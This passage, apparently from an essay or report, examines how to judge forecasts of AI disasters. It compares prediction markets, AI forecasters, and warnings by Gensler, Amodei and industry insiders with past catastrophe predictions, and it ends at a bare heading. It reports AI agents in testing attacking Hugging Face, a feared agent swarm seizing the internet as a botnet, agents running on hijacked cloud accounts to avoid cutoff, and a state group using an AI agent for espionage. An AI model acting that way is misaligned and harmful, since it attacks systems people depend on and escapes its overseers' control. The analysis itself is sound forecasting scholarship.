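Other prices contradict each other. In April 2025, Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* had nine traders and a price of 18%. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* had eight traders and prices of 3%, 7% and 5% for the periods up to 2040, or 15% in total. A disaster that kills ten million people also kills one million, so it can't be more likely. The questions are worded differently, which may explain part of the discrepancy. But in another Manifold series, whose questions differed only in the number of deaths, the price for 10,000 deaths before 2029 was 56%, while the price for 1,000 deaths was 55%.

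With real money and many traders, such an error would not last. A trader could pay 55 cents for a share that returns a dollar if at least 1,000 people die, and 44 cents for one that returns a dollar if fewer than 10,000 die. At least one share must pay out, so the trader spends 99 cents and is sure to get a dollar back. If between 1,000 and 10,000 people die, both pay out. But on Manifold the guaranteed profit was one cent of play money, which the trader would have to wait years to collect.

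Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI*, which had only three traders, shows how an average can mislead. The traders gave a 64% chance that the worst three days before the deadline in 2027 would bring fewer than 100 deaths or less than $100 million in damage, but the page displayed an "expected" toll of 142,000 deaths or $142 billion. If each range is represented by its midpoint, the outcomes below 100,000 deaths contribute only about 3,000 to that average. The rest comes from the 5% chance of more than 100,000 deaths, so a disaster in that range would have to kill about 2.8 million people on average. The traders did not have to consider whether that figure was realistic.

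Two other questions have the same weakness. In December 2025, Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* stood at 70%, again with three traders. In May 2026, 26 traders on Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident that causes over…* gave a 25% chance that an AI system out of its developers' control would do more than $100 million of damage during 2026. That forecast will be among the first of these to be graded.

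### Forecasts made by AI

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts of catastrophic risk made by a group of AI models. According to its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with its reasons. The models repeat this every week for several thresholds and time periods.

That could fix some of the problems above. A program can run the same question with thresholds of 50, 1,000 and a million deaths and check that the probabilities fall as the threshold rises. Weekly forecasts would also show whether a change follows an event or comes from different people answering. The models are not an independent check on the human panels, though, because their searches can turn up LEAP's published medians, and their forecasts may be those medians with small adjustments.

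AI-generated forecasts depend on definitions as much as human forecasts do. FutureSearch's *Will AI fall significantly out of alignment with human needs and goals* gives a 59% chance that AI will do measurable, systemic damage to society by 2046. According to the forecast's explanation, the number is high because the definition is unusually broad and includes deliberate misuse, concentration of power and the erosion of democracy. The 59% is close to the 62% from LEAP's experts, but neither confirms the other, because FutureSearch's definition could include an election that AI helped to corrupt, even if no one died.

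AI forecasters already match the best humans on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else does, among the remaining challenges. This matters for the 2030s because LEAP's answers about timing are also conditional forecasts.

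## Warnings from officials and heads of AI companies

Most people hear warnings of AI disasters from regulators or chief executives in the news, not from forecasting panels. These officials and executives rarely give a probability or define the event, so it takes some effort to work out what they have predicted.

In October 2023 Gary Gensler warned of a "nearly unavoidable" financial crisis. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a lasting network of hijacked computers). He was reacting to the July incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. In October 2026 Curi reported that many AI industry insiders expected a major event within 6 to 12 months.

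| | Gensler | Amodei | Industry insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A financial crisis traced to one model or data supplier | AI agents become able to take over the internet | An event, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts off banking, internet, power or water |
| Date | By October 2033 | March to September 2027 | By October 2027 |
| Probability implied | 90% or more | None | Over 50% |
| Condition | No swift government intervention | More capable agents that are no better aligned | None reported |
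| What would show it wrong | No such crisis by the deadline | Tests in which the best agents fail | No such event by the deadline |

Only Gensler's deadline reaches the 2030s, and it covers less than four years of them. The other two warnings still matter for that decade because people will be able to check them by late 2027, and because Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing after that if AI becomes more powerful without adequate guardrails.

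### Two readings of "nearly unavoidable"

If "nearly unavoidable" means a 90% chance over ten years, the hazard rate is about 23% a year. The economists Luc Laeven and Fabián Valencia's database of banking crises from 1970 to 2017 lists two in the United States, beginning in 1988 and 2007. That is a rate of about 4% a year, or a 34% chance of at least one crisis per decade. On this reading, Gensler was predicting that AI would make crises more than five times as frequent. But he may have meant smaller crises, since he suggested that the trouble might be in the mortgage market or one sector of the stock market.

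He could also have meant that crises will happen as often as before, and that investigators will find a shared model behind the next one. If the chance of a crisis is 34%, and the chance that such a model is at the center of it is 90%, the chance of a crisis centered on a shared model is 31%. His remark can therefore support a forecast of 90% or 31%, depending on whether AI makes crises more frequent or only changes how they happen.

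His more recent comments fit the second reading better. In *On AI in Finance* (2026), a podcast interview from May, Gensler said that "some future financial crisis, maybe in the 2030s" would have a widely used model at its core. He compared this model to the virtual assistant in the film *Her*, who turns out to be talking to thousands of other people, and imagined thousands of banks and insurers left without it when it goes offline. This broadens the prediction, because an outage at a model's supplier could now count, not only a wave of similar trades.

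In November 2026, Gensler made a different prediction, telling CNN that a downturn would begin before the 2028 election and might be a soft recession or "something more dramatic" (Wilkins, 2026). According to Kommersant's *Экс-глава SEC Генслер* (2026), he expects it to resemble the dot-com crash and be milder than 2008, with companies that rent out AI chips suffering first. In another interview, introduced on his podcast's site in *Agents of Tech* (2026), he expected "some breakage" in 18 to 30 months, or roughly May 2028 to May 2029.

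If that recession comes, some people will wrongly say that he predicted it in 2023, because his dates then were so loose. Losses from building too many data centers would support his 2026 prediction, but they would support the 2023 one only if investigators also found that firms had relied on a shared model.

It seems fair to grade Gensler's 2023 forecast as if it had no condition, because the swift intervention that might have averted a crisis never came. The Financial Times had reported the crisis as nearly unavoidable "without swift intervention", according to American Action Forum's *Financial Stability and AI*. The SEC had proposed a rule on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology that July, but Gensler conceded that it might not reach the technology companies that supply the models, as The Washington Times reported. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, after he had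 left. He may never have expected regulation to prevent a crisis. Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* notes that in a 2020 paper he had called the available remedies "insufficient to the task".

More than three of the ten years have passed without such a crisis. Someone who began with a 90% probability and assumed the risk was constant over time should now give about 80% for the rest of the period.

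### From "could" to "will"

Amodei hedged his warning, calling it "my worry" that a swarm "could" be "capable" of a takeover, "potentially" causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave a date for only the first of the three conditions a takeover requires: agents must have the ability, they must escape or somebody must release them, and defenders must fail to stop them.

Someone could fully share Amodei's worry and still think a takeover is very unlikely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that agents have the ability by September 2027. If they do, suppose there is a 10% chance that a swarm tries to use it within a year, and a 30% chance that an attempt succeeds. The chance of a takeover in that first year is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 1.5%.

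However, agents would still have the ability after the first year. If they had it throughout the 2030s and the other two chances stayed the same, the yearly risk would be 3%, and the chance of at least one takeover in the decade would be 26%. Defenders would improve, so the real risk could be much lower. Even so, a claim about what AI could do in 2027 may matter more for the following decade than for 2027.

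News reports dropped some of the hedges. In *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (2026), Berkowitz wrote that Amodei had warned that swarms "could take over the internet" as soon as six months from then, omitting the word "capable". Less than four weeks after the essay appeared, Curi wrote that many top AI researchers and executives believe a major incident "is inevitable". Those words link to an article about Amodei's warning in which nobody calls an incident inevitable. Curi's statement may still be accurate, because she had also interviewed insiders.

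Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed with Amodei that companies need to "pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*). Altman was endorsing a policy, and the statement Franzen quotes does not mention a botnet or a date, so it shouldn't count as a second forecast of the same event.

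Even careful readers disagree about what such words mean. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, gave an example in his essay *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his team had written that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Kent had meant about a 65% chance. When he asked his colleagues, who had all approved the phrase, what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

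Andrew and Michael Mauboussin found a similar spread when they surveyed the public in 2018, with interpretations of "a real possibility" ranging from roughly 20% to 80%. Official definitions also differ. U.S. intelligence analysts use "likely" for a chance of 55% to 80%, while the UN's climate panel uses it for anything above 66%, so only the intelligence analysts would call an event with a 60% chance "likely".

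"Could" is even harder to turn into a number, because it fits almost any probability above zero. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková reported in *Can > Will* (2013) that speakers tend to use "can" for the most extreme outcomes, but listeners think those outcomes are fairly probable. If people treat "could" the same way, Amodei may have described a bad case that many of his readers took for a prediction.

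Insiders who "believe" that an event "will" happen are making a stronger claim, which suggests a probability above 50%, and perhaps 70% or more. A 70% chance of at least one event in a year corresponds to a rate of 1.2 events a year, almost 40 times the rate of about 0.03 a year that the LEAP experts' answers imply for the years to 2031. Different definitions could explain much of that gap. The LEAP question has a high threshold, while a brief failure of one bank's website might count as an event that shuts down access to financial services.

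### Could agents take over the whole internet?

Security experts criticized Amodei's scenario within days. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, said in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive. The internet combines many networks and technologies, so no single attack method would work on all of them. She thought it was more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice.

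Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that a swarm of AI agents costs more to run than an ordinary botnet. A botnet can hijack poorly protected devices and keep using them for almost nothing, but the agents need a large model and the computing power to run it. If they use a commercial model, its supplier can notice them and cut them off. If they use a freely downloadable one, somebody has to pay for the computers. Lee called this a "leash" that defenders have never had on a botnet.

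This is the best of the objections because it identifies something defenders could monitor. It is less reassuring if the agents can break into cloud accounts, since a swarm might then run on computing power billed to other people, at least until they noticed the charges.

Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and said such predictions skip the steps between concept and reality. That is a fair criticism of Amodei's essay, in which he gave reasons for thinking that AI is advancing faster but did not explain how agents would go from attacking some systems to controlling all of them.

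Other experts thought agents could do great damage without controlling everything. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin swarms could already cause "many billions in damage" by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, said thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could be disruptive.

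The doubters have the stronger case that nobody can seize the whole internet, but an attack could be very expensive without doing that. The CrowdStrike outage cost about $15 billion worldwide by one estimate, although it affected only some Windows computers. Losses in the hundreds of billions would require an event more than ten times as costly, which is still far short of a complete takeover.

### Writing questions that can resolve

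Turning a warning into a testable question means making choices the speaker left open. The table shows one possible way to do this for each warning. Amodei's warning needs two questions, one about whether the ability will exist and one about whether the event will happen.

| Warning | Testable question | Added | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gensler | By October 16, 2033, will the United States have a financial crisis that costs at least $100 billion and that an official inquiry blames mainly on firms' use of one AI model? | A country, a size and a judge | Crises traced to a shared data supplier; the condition about regulation |
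| Amodei: ability | By September 12, 2027, will outside evaluators report that AI agents took over most of a large, varied and normally defended test network and held it for a week? | A test and a duration | The real internet |
| Amodei: event | By September 12, 2027, will AI agents that nobody told to attack hijack 100 million devices or do $100 billion in damage? | The claim that it will happen | The word "could"; "the entire internet" |
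| Insiders | By October 9, 2027, will an attack or failure that needed AI cut off banking, internet, power or water for a million people for 24 hours? | A size, a duration and a role for AI | Shorter or smaller events |

The thresholds are judgment calls, and they can change the answer. A threshold of one million hijacked devices would be too low for Amodei's scenario, because the Conficker worm infected several million computers in 2008 and 2009 without any AI. The 24-hour rule in the last question may be too strict. It would exclude the ten-hour blackout in Spain and Portugal even if AI had caused it, although most people would surely call that a major event.

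Amodei and the insiders both gave a period of "6 to 12 months", which could mean any time within a year or only the second half of it. The questions above count anything that happens by the end of the 12 months, since it seems unreasonable to mark forecasters down because a disaster they predicted came early. On a stricter reading, an attack in November 2026 would be too soon to confirm the insiders' forecast.

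The answer to the question about ability depends on who runs the test. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and he reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had begun working with them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf doubts that these evaluators can be independent. He asks who will pay them and notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees they work beside will eventually apply to join them. A better version of the question would name an evaluator that receives no money from any AI company and can publish without a company's permission.

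In his November essay, Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries "some fixed, random probability of disaster" and argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments do. That is reasonable, but like Gensler's condition, it also makes the forecast harder to grade, because a year without a takeover could mean either that a slowdown worked or that there was never any danger.

He could reduce this problem by giving two probabilities in advance, one if companies limit the pace of progress and one if they don't. If he gave 2% and 20%, for example, readers would know how much he thinks limiting the pace would reduce the risk. Only one of the two forecasts could be graded, because companies will either limit the pace or not. A written definition of "limit the pace" would at least stop people from deciding afterwards which forecast applied.

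None of the three speakers has accepted this wording. If one of the questions resolves as No, the speaker can fairly object that someone else defined the event. A journalist could prevent that by asking during the interview, "What would have to happen by October 2027 for you to say you were wrong?"

### What the speakers know and what they want

Each speaker has information that the public lacks. Amodei sees models before their release and hears about failures inside his company, so his opinion about what agents will soon be able to do deserves considerable weight. He has no similar advantage in predicting how well banks, telephone companies and governments would respond, so his expertise supports the claim that AI could cause a disaster much better than the claim that it will.

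As SEC chair, Gensler could see how brokers and funds behaved, but he did not supervise the companies that built the models. VICE quotes him as saying that most regulation concerns individual institutions, which makes it hard to address a weakness they all share. His experience is more useful for judging how trouble spreads among financial firms than for predicting how many of them would adopt the same model, or when.

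He also had something to gain in 2023, when he was seeking support for the SEC's proposed rule. Financial officers from 15 states complained that the SEC had offered no real-world examples to justify its fears. The American Action Forum, a think tank that usually opposes new regulation, wrote that his comments seemed motivated more by a "land grab" than by reality.

Gensler's statements over the years give a rough way to check this accusation.

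| Date | His position | What he said about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Professor at MIT | Deep learning is "likely to increase systemic risks" |
| July 2023 | SEC chair, about to propose a rule | It "may heighten financial fragility" |
| August 2023 | SEC chair, seeking support for the rule | It "will be the center of future crises" |
| October 2023 | SEC chair, facing opposition to the rule | A crisis is "nearly unavoidable" without intervention |
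| May 2026 | Professor at MIT again | It will be at the core of a crisis, "maybe in the 2030s" |

The 2020 wording comes from "Deep Learning and Financial Stability", a paper Gensler wrote with Lily Bailey. Vereckey's *This 2020 paper details SEC chair’s concerns about AI and finance* describes it as outlining five ways AI could lead to future crises. *SEC Chair Gary Gensler predicts A.I. ‘will be the center of future* (Morris and Daniel, 2023) reports the August remark. Gensler held the basic view before he had a rule to promote and still held it after the rule had failed, so it was probably sincere. But his language was strongest while he needed support. A forecaster should take his argument seriously but give little weight to the words "nearly unavoidable".

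Amodei has incentives both to issue warnings and to avoid them. A warning that AI may soon be powerful enough to take over the internet also advertises what AI can do, and Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require competitors to adopt practices that Anthropic already has. But a company preparing to go public has good reason not to frighten investors, and strict limits on progress would hurt the leading company most. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture.

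Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic's actions suggest real but limited concern. It accepted the burden of outside evaluation but did not pause development or slow its own training runs. In November Amodei wrote that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, though he is not a neutral judge of that.

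Under Bayes' rule, how much a warning should change a reader's mind depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to give it if the danger were real than if it were not. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. An executive who benefits from alarm would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real and 60% if it were not. That warning should raise the reader's estimate only to 27%. If the warning came instead from someone who usually reassures people, and who would give it 50% of the time if the danger were real and 5% if it were not, the estimate should rise to 71%.

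The security experts quoted above speak for four companies that all sell security products or services, so alarm is good for their business. The doubts of Dhamani and Notch therefore deserve a little more weight than the worries of Madduluri and Nelson.

OpenAI's reply to Curi is much less informative. A spokesperson said that the company's preparedness exercises cover a range of scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable". Almost any company would say the same, whatever its staff believed, because calling a disaster inevitable would alarm customers and might invite lawsuits. The statement is also compatible with either a 1% or a 90% chance of disaster, so it doesn't contradict the insiders, who were giving their own opinions rather than describing the exercises. Anthropic declined to comment, which is no evidence either way.

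The exercises are weak evidence that executives expect a disaster. Curi notes that the Pentagon has run war games for decades, and organizations often rehearse for events they consider unlikely. According to Curi, AI executives know that regulation cannot pass now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a first catastrophe. That gives them a reason to plan for one even if they think the chance is small.

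Anonymity makes the insiders' forecast more honest, because they can contradict their employers' public positions, but less careful, because they lose nothing if they turn out to be wrong in October 2027. "Many" insiders could mean eight out of ten or eight out of a hundred, and the most worried may have been the most willing to talk. The forecast would have been far more useful if Curi had asked each insider for a probability and published the median and the number of people who answered, even without names.

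## How earlier predictions of disaster turned out

Gensler's and Amodei's deadlines are still in the future, but most deadlines have passed for similar warnings about nuclear terrorism, engineered viruses, hackers and computer bugs. The table lists six well-known examples.

| Threat and year of prediction | Wording or claim | Probability | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological disaster (2002) | "one million casualties in a single event" | None, but the forecaster made an even bet | A six-month period starting by the end of 2020 | No under the agreed rule; the facts are disputed |
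| Year 2000 bug (late 1990s) | A global recession | 70% | 2000 | No |
| Nuclear terrorism (2004) | "more likely than not" | 51% | End of 2014 | No |
| Nuclear attack by anyone (2005) | "an attack involving a nuclear explosion" | 20% (median of 79 experts) | 2015 | No |
| Cyberattack on the United States (2012) | A "cyber Pearl Harbor" | None | None | Nothing on that scale |
| AI and elections (2024) | False information is the worst short-term global risk | None | Early 2026 | Little measurable effect on the 2024 elections |

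None of the six clearly came true. That is a reason to be wary of confident warnings, but a weaker one than it seems.

### Nuclear terrorism within ten years

In his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison wrote that terrorists would "more likely than not" explode a nuclear bomb somewhere in the world in the next decade, unless governments did much more to prevent it. In a 2018 article with the same title, he reports that he bet colleagues $51 against their $49 that an attack would come by the end of 2014, and was happy to lose.

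Allison denies that this result proved him wrong. He compares his forecast to a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, because a single tails is very weak evidence against those odds. He thinks it would take "a lifetime of successive decades" without an attack to reject his estimate.

Judging a forecast takes less time when it can be compared with a rival. In 2005 David Albright, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, put the chance of an attack within ten years at less than 1%. A reader who at first thought the two men equally likely to be right should have been about 67% confident in Albright's figure after one decade without an attack, and about 80% after two.

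The second of those decades is the better test. Allison's first forecast assumed that governments would stay "on autopilot", as he put it in an article for Harvard's Belfer Center, but they acted. By 2018 they had removed all weapons-usable nuclear material from more than a dozen countries and shut down or converted over 50 research reactors, and American forces had killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders. Allison weighed these gains against new dangers, such as North Korea's growing arsenal, and again put the odds of an attack at 51% or higher, this time by the end of 2024. That forecast failed too, and prevention before 2018 can't explain why, because he had already taken it into account.

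Other specialists' estimates varied widely. Scouras's *Framing the Questions* lists several for the chance of a terrorist nuclear attack within a decade, including 50% from William Perry, a former defense secretary, and 29% from Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher. In 2007, Richard Garwin, who helped design the hydrogen bomb, put the risk to an American or European city at 10% to 20% a year. His forecast looks the least accurate in hindsight, because the chance of no attack over the next 18 years would have been 15% at a risk of 10% a year and 2% at 20% a year.

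Scouras notes that intuitive estimates tend to be close to either 1% or 50%. People may use 1% to mean "very unlikely" and 50% to mean "I don't know". Allison admitted in another article for the Belfer Center that there is no established way to estimate the probability of such an unprecedented event.

### The experts Senator Lugar asked

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 security experts and received 85 replies. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports their forecasts for four kinds of attack anywhere in the world.

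| Attack | Median, five years | Median, ten years | Result by 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 20% | None |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 10% | 20% | None |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 15% | 15% | Disputable |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major part of a city | 25% | 40% | None |

The chemical question required "numerous fatalities" but did not define "numerous". In 2007, insurgents in Iraq blew up trucks carrying chlorine and killed dozens of people, though the explosions probably killed more of them than the gas did. A sarin attack near Damascus in 2013 killed hundreds, but Western governments blamed the Syrian government, not terrorists.

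The experts did better at predicting how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons. More than 78% expected one or two new nuclear powers within five years, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. About as many expected two to five within ten years, but North Korea was the only one.

Lugar estimated that the risk of at least one of the four attacks was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. He warned that the risks were not independent, so nobody could simply multiply them together. But treating the median estimates as independent gives 48% and 67%, close to his figures. If the same few terrorist groups posed most of the danger, the ten-year risk could have been as low as 40%, the median estimate for a dirty bomb alone.

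Most of the individual answers can't be refuted. For someone who gave a nuclear attack a 20% chance, ten years without one was still the most likely result. Only the four experts who said 100% were certainly wrong. Scouras criticizes the survey report for highlighting the 29% average without the standard deviation, which was about 26 percentage points. He sees no consensus in the answers because they ranged from 0% to 100%. One participant made fun of the group's pessimism before the first deadline, in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009).

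### A bet that facts could not settle

The British astronomer Martin Rees predicted in 2002 that one act of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause at least a million casualties within a six-month period starting before 2021. In 2017 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against him, with the winnings going to charity. Rees "fervently hoped to lose", so his bet is a poor guide to how likely he thought the disaster was.

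*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees 2021), a joint account by the two men, gives their reasons. Pinker argued that few people want senseless destruction and that even fewer have the skill and discipline to engineer a virus. He also thought any unprecedented extreme event was unlikely. Rees replied that rare, extreme events account for most of the risk from biotechnology, and that one success would be too many if the harm spread worldwide.

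Then Covid-19 killed far more than a million people. The bet excluded natural pandemics, but the two men agreed that Rees would win if the virus had escaped from a laboratory. In January 2021 most experts thought it had jumped from animals to humans. Pinker could have claimed victory, but he and Rees chose to wait for better evidence.

According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Rees and Pinker agreed in 2022 on a rule for settling their bet. Rees would win if at least two of 11 listed public health agencies said by the end of 2024 that Covid-19 was more likely than not to have come from a laboratory. The rule came from the Metaculus question *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), which resolved as No, so Pinker won.

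Ridley thought the rule would produce the wrong winner. One of the agencies no longer existed, China's was never going to blame a Chinese laboratory, and most of the others had taken no position. The result therefore depended more on whether health officials were willing to commit themselves than on where the virus came from. Pinker told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60%. In *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator, Pinker (2024) called the original bet "too-vague-to-settle" and agreed that winning it did not resolve the scientific question.

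Later investigations haven't resolved COVID's origin either. Less than four weeks after the deadline, Klepper (2025) reported in *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* that the agency considered a lab origin most likely but had low confidence in that finding. In June 2025, the head of a World Health Organization expert group said that most scientific data pointed to animals, but that the group could not get the data it needed to evaluate a laboratory accident, according to ASCP's *WHO Expert Group Unable To Determine Consensus Answer On COVID-19’s Origin* (2025).

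Listing Rees's prediction as a plain failure would be misleading. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that a laboratory leak occurred should count the prediction as 0.4 of a success. It could be similarly uncertain whether AI caused a disaster if, for example, a power grid failed and the logs needed to identify the cause were lost.

### Three warnings about computers

On October 11, 2012, U.S. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta told an audience of business executives that attackers could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate cities' water or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. In the speech, *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (2012), he said several such attacks at once could be a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. He gave no probability or date, and urged Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill. Garamone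 (2012), in *Panetta spells out DOD roles in cyberdefense*, notes that Panetta had already used the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" many times.

No cyberattack on the United States has come close to what Panetta described, but hackers have done some of it on a smaller scale. In December 2015 they cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost companies around the world about $10 billion. Panetta's 2012 warning was too vague to tell whether he was predicting a $10 billion cyberattack within five years, which happened, or mass deaths, which did not.

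The Year 2000 bug arose because many older programs stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. People feared that banks, power stations and aircraft would fail at midnight on 1 January 2000. The Wall Street economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a global recession at 70%. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and the failures that followed were mostly minor. In one of the more serious failures, a British hospital laboratory gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a test for Down syndrome. The world economy grew by more than 4% in 2000.

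Pinker cited the Y2K bug as a doomsday prediction that proved false, but many programmers say their repairs prevented a disaster. Countries that prepared much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious problems, which is some evidence against the programmers' claim. However, those countries used software that suppliers had repaired for all their customers, and many of their services relied less on computers. Some of the spending was probably unnecessary, but nobody can tell from the quiet New Year how bad the failures would have been without any repairs.

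The main fear about AI in the 2024 elections was that it would flood voters with convincing fakes. In January of that year, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked false information as the most severe global risk over the next two years, partly because of AI and the coming elections. Some fakes did appear, including calls before the New Hampshire primary that imitated President Biden's voice and told voters not to vote. But Meta reported in December that AI content had made up less than 1% of the political and election misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections.

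Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024. The intelligence reports behind the decision mainly described coordinated promotion of one candidate on TikTok, rather than AI fakes. A forecast of "a disrupted election" could therefore count as correct only if it did not name AI as the cause.

### AI questions that have closed

Forecasting platforms have already resolved a few questions about AI disasters. Three on Metaculus had deadlines at the end of 2024.

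| Event before 2025 | Forecasters | Displayed probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cyberattack causes an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion | 84 | 0.5% | No |
| AI halts a stock exchange for more than 24 hours | 73 | 0.3% | No |
| Major cyberattack makes important use of a language model | 132 | 0.4% | No |

The first is the G20 question from dschwarz and will_aldred. The others are two Metaculus questions from 2023, *Will a stock exchange halt trading for >24 hours* and *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs*.

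The forecasters were right, but the test was easy. The displayed probabilities are probably the final ones, made just before the January 1 deadline, when any sensible person would give a low number. The forecasts from 2023 would be more informative. If the events were independent, a forecaster who gave each one a 20% chance at the start would still have expected all three to resolve as No with about 51% probability.

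The answer to the third question was No at the end of 2024, but it might have been different a year later. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's programming agent for most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) cites a survey from about that time in which half of the respondents at critical infrastructure organizations said they had already faced an AI-powered attack.

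### Disasters that most forecasters missed

Experts have also failed to predict disasters that did happen. In March 2007 the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Ben Bernanke, told Congress that the effect of problems in the market for risky mortgages "seems likely to be contained". In April the International Monetary Fund said that risks to the world economy had become less threatening and forecast that it would grow 4.9% in 2008. Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and in 2009 the world economy shrank for the first time in decades.

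A few people had seen the danger, including Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist. In 2005 he warned a conference of central bankers that financial firms had strong incentives to take hidden risks that could end in a crisis. He gave no date or probability, so nobody could have graded his warning as a forecast, but regulators would have done well to act on it. Gensler's warning, though also vague, may have identified a real weakness too.

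The terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 surprised most people, and many then overestimated the risk of another large attack. Allison thinks someone who bet soon afterwards that the United States would go 16 years without another terrorist attack that killed more than 100 people could have got odds of 1,000 to 1. That bet would have won. If an AI disaster happens in the early 2030s, forecasters will probably raise their estimates of the chance of a second one sharply, and some of the increase may be an overreaction.

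Before Covid-19, epidemiologists had warned for years that a severe pandemic would come eventually. They had no means of predicting the date, and hardly anyone in the middle of 2019 expected one within a year. Forecasts of an AI disaster "in the 2030s" are less demanding because they specify only the decade.

### The 2022 tournament

Lists of famous predictions leave out most forecasts, so a better test is to collect many forecasts in advance and grade all of them. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers.

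Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But the typical individual did not beat two very simple methods, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change method, but it did not beat the trend-extension method.

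Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems actually achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
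| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The same advance in language models was behind all four results, so it is fairer to say that the superforecasters made one large mistake than four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied odds of about 32,000 to 1 against all four happening.

Forecasters have also overestimated new technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on these climate questions.

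Forecasters' underestimates of AI progress don't prove that they also underestimate the risk of AI disasters. A system that can win a mathematics medal endangers people only when someone puts it in charge of something dangerous or uses it to attack others. But anyone who estimated a low risk because they expected AI to improve slowly should have raised that estimate by now.

Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions also had almost no correlation with how worried they were about long-term risks through 2100. So when superforecasters and experts disagree about the 2030s, their short-term records are little help in choosing between them.

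The success of the no-change method shows how such records can mislead. If a kind of disaster happens once in 40 years, a person who predicts "no disaster" every year will be right 39 times and look better than most experts, but will be wrong in the year when a warning would have been most useful. A fair scoring rule reduces this problem by penalizing false certainty, but even with a good rule, one disaster is too little evidence to reliably tell a wise skeptic from a complacent one.

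### Why nobody can simply count the failures

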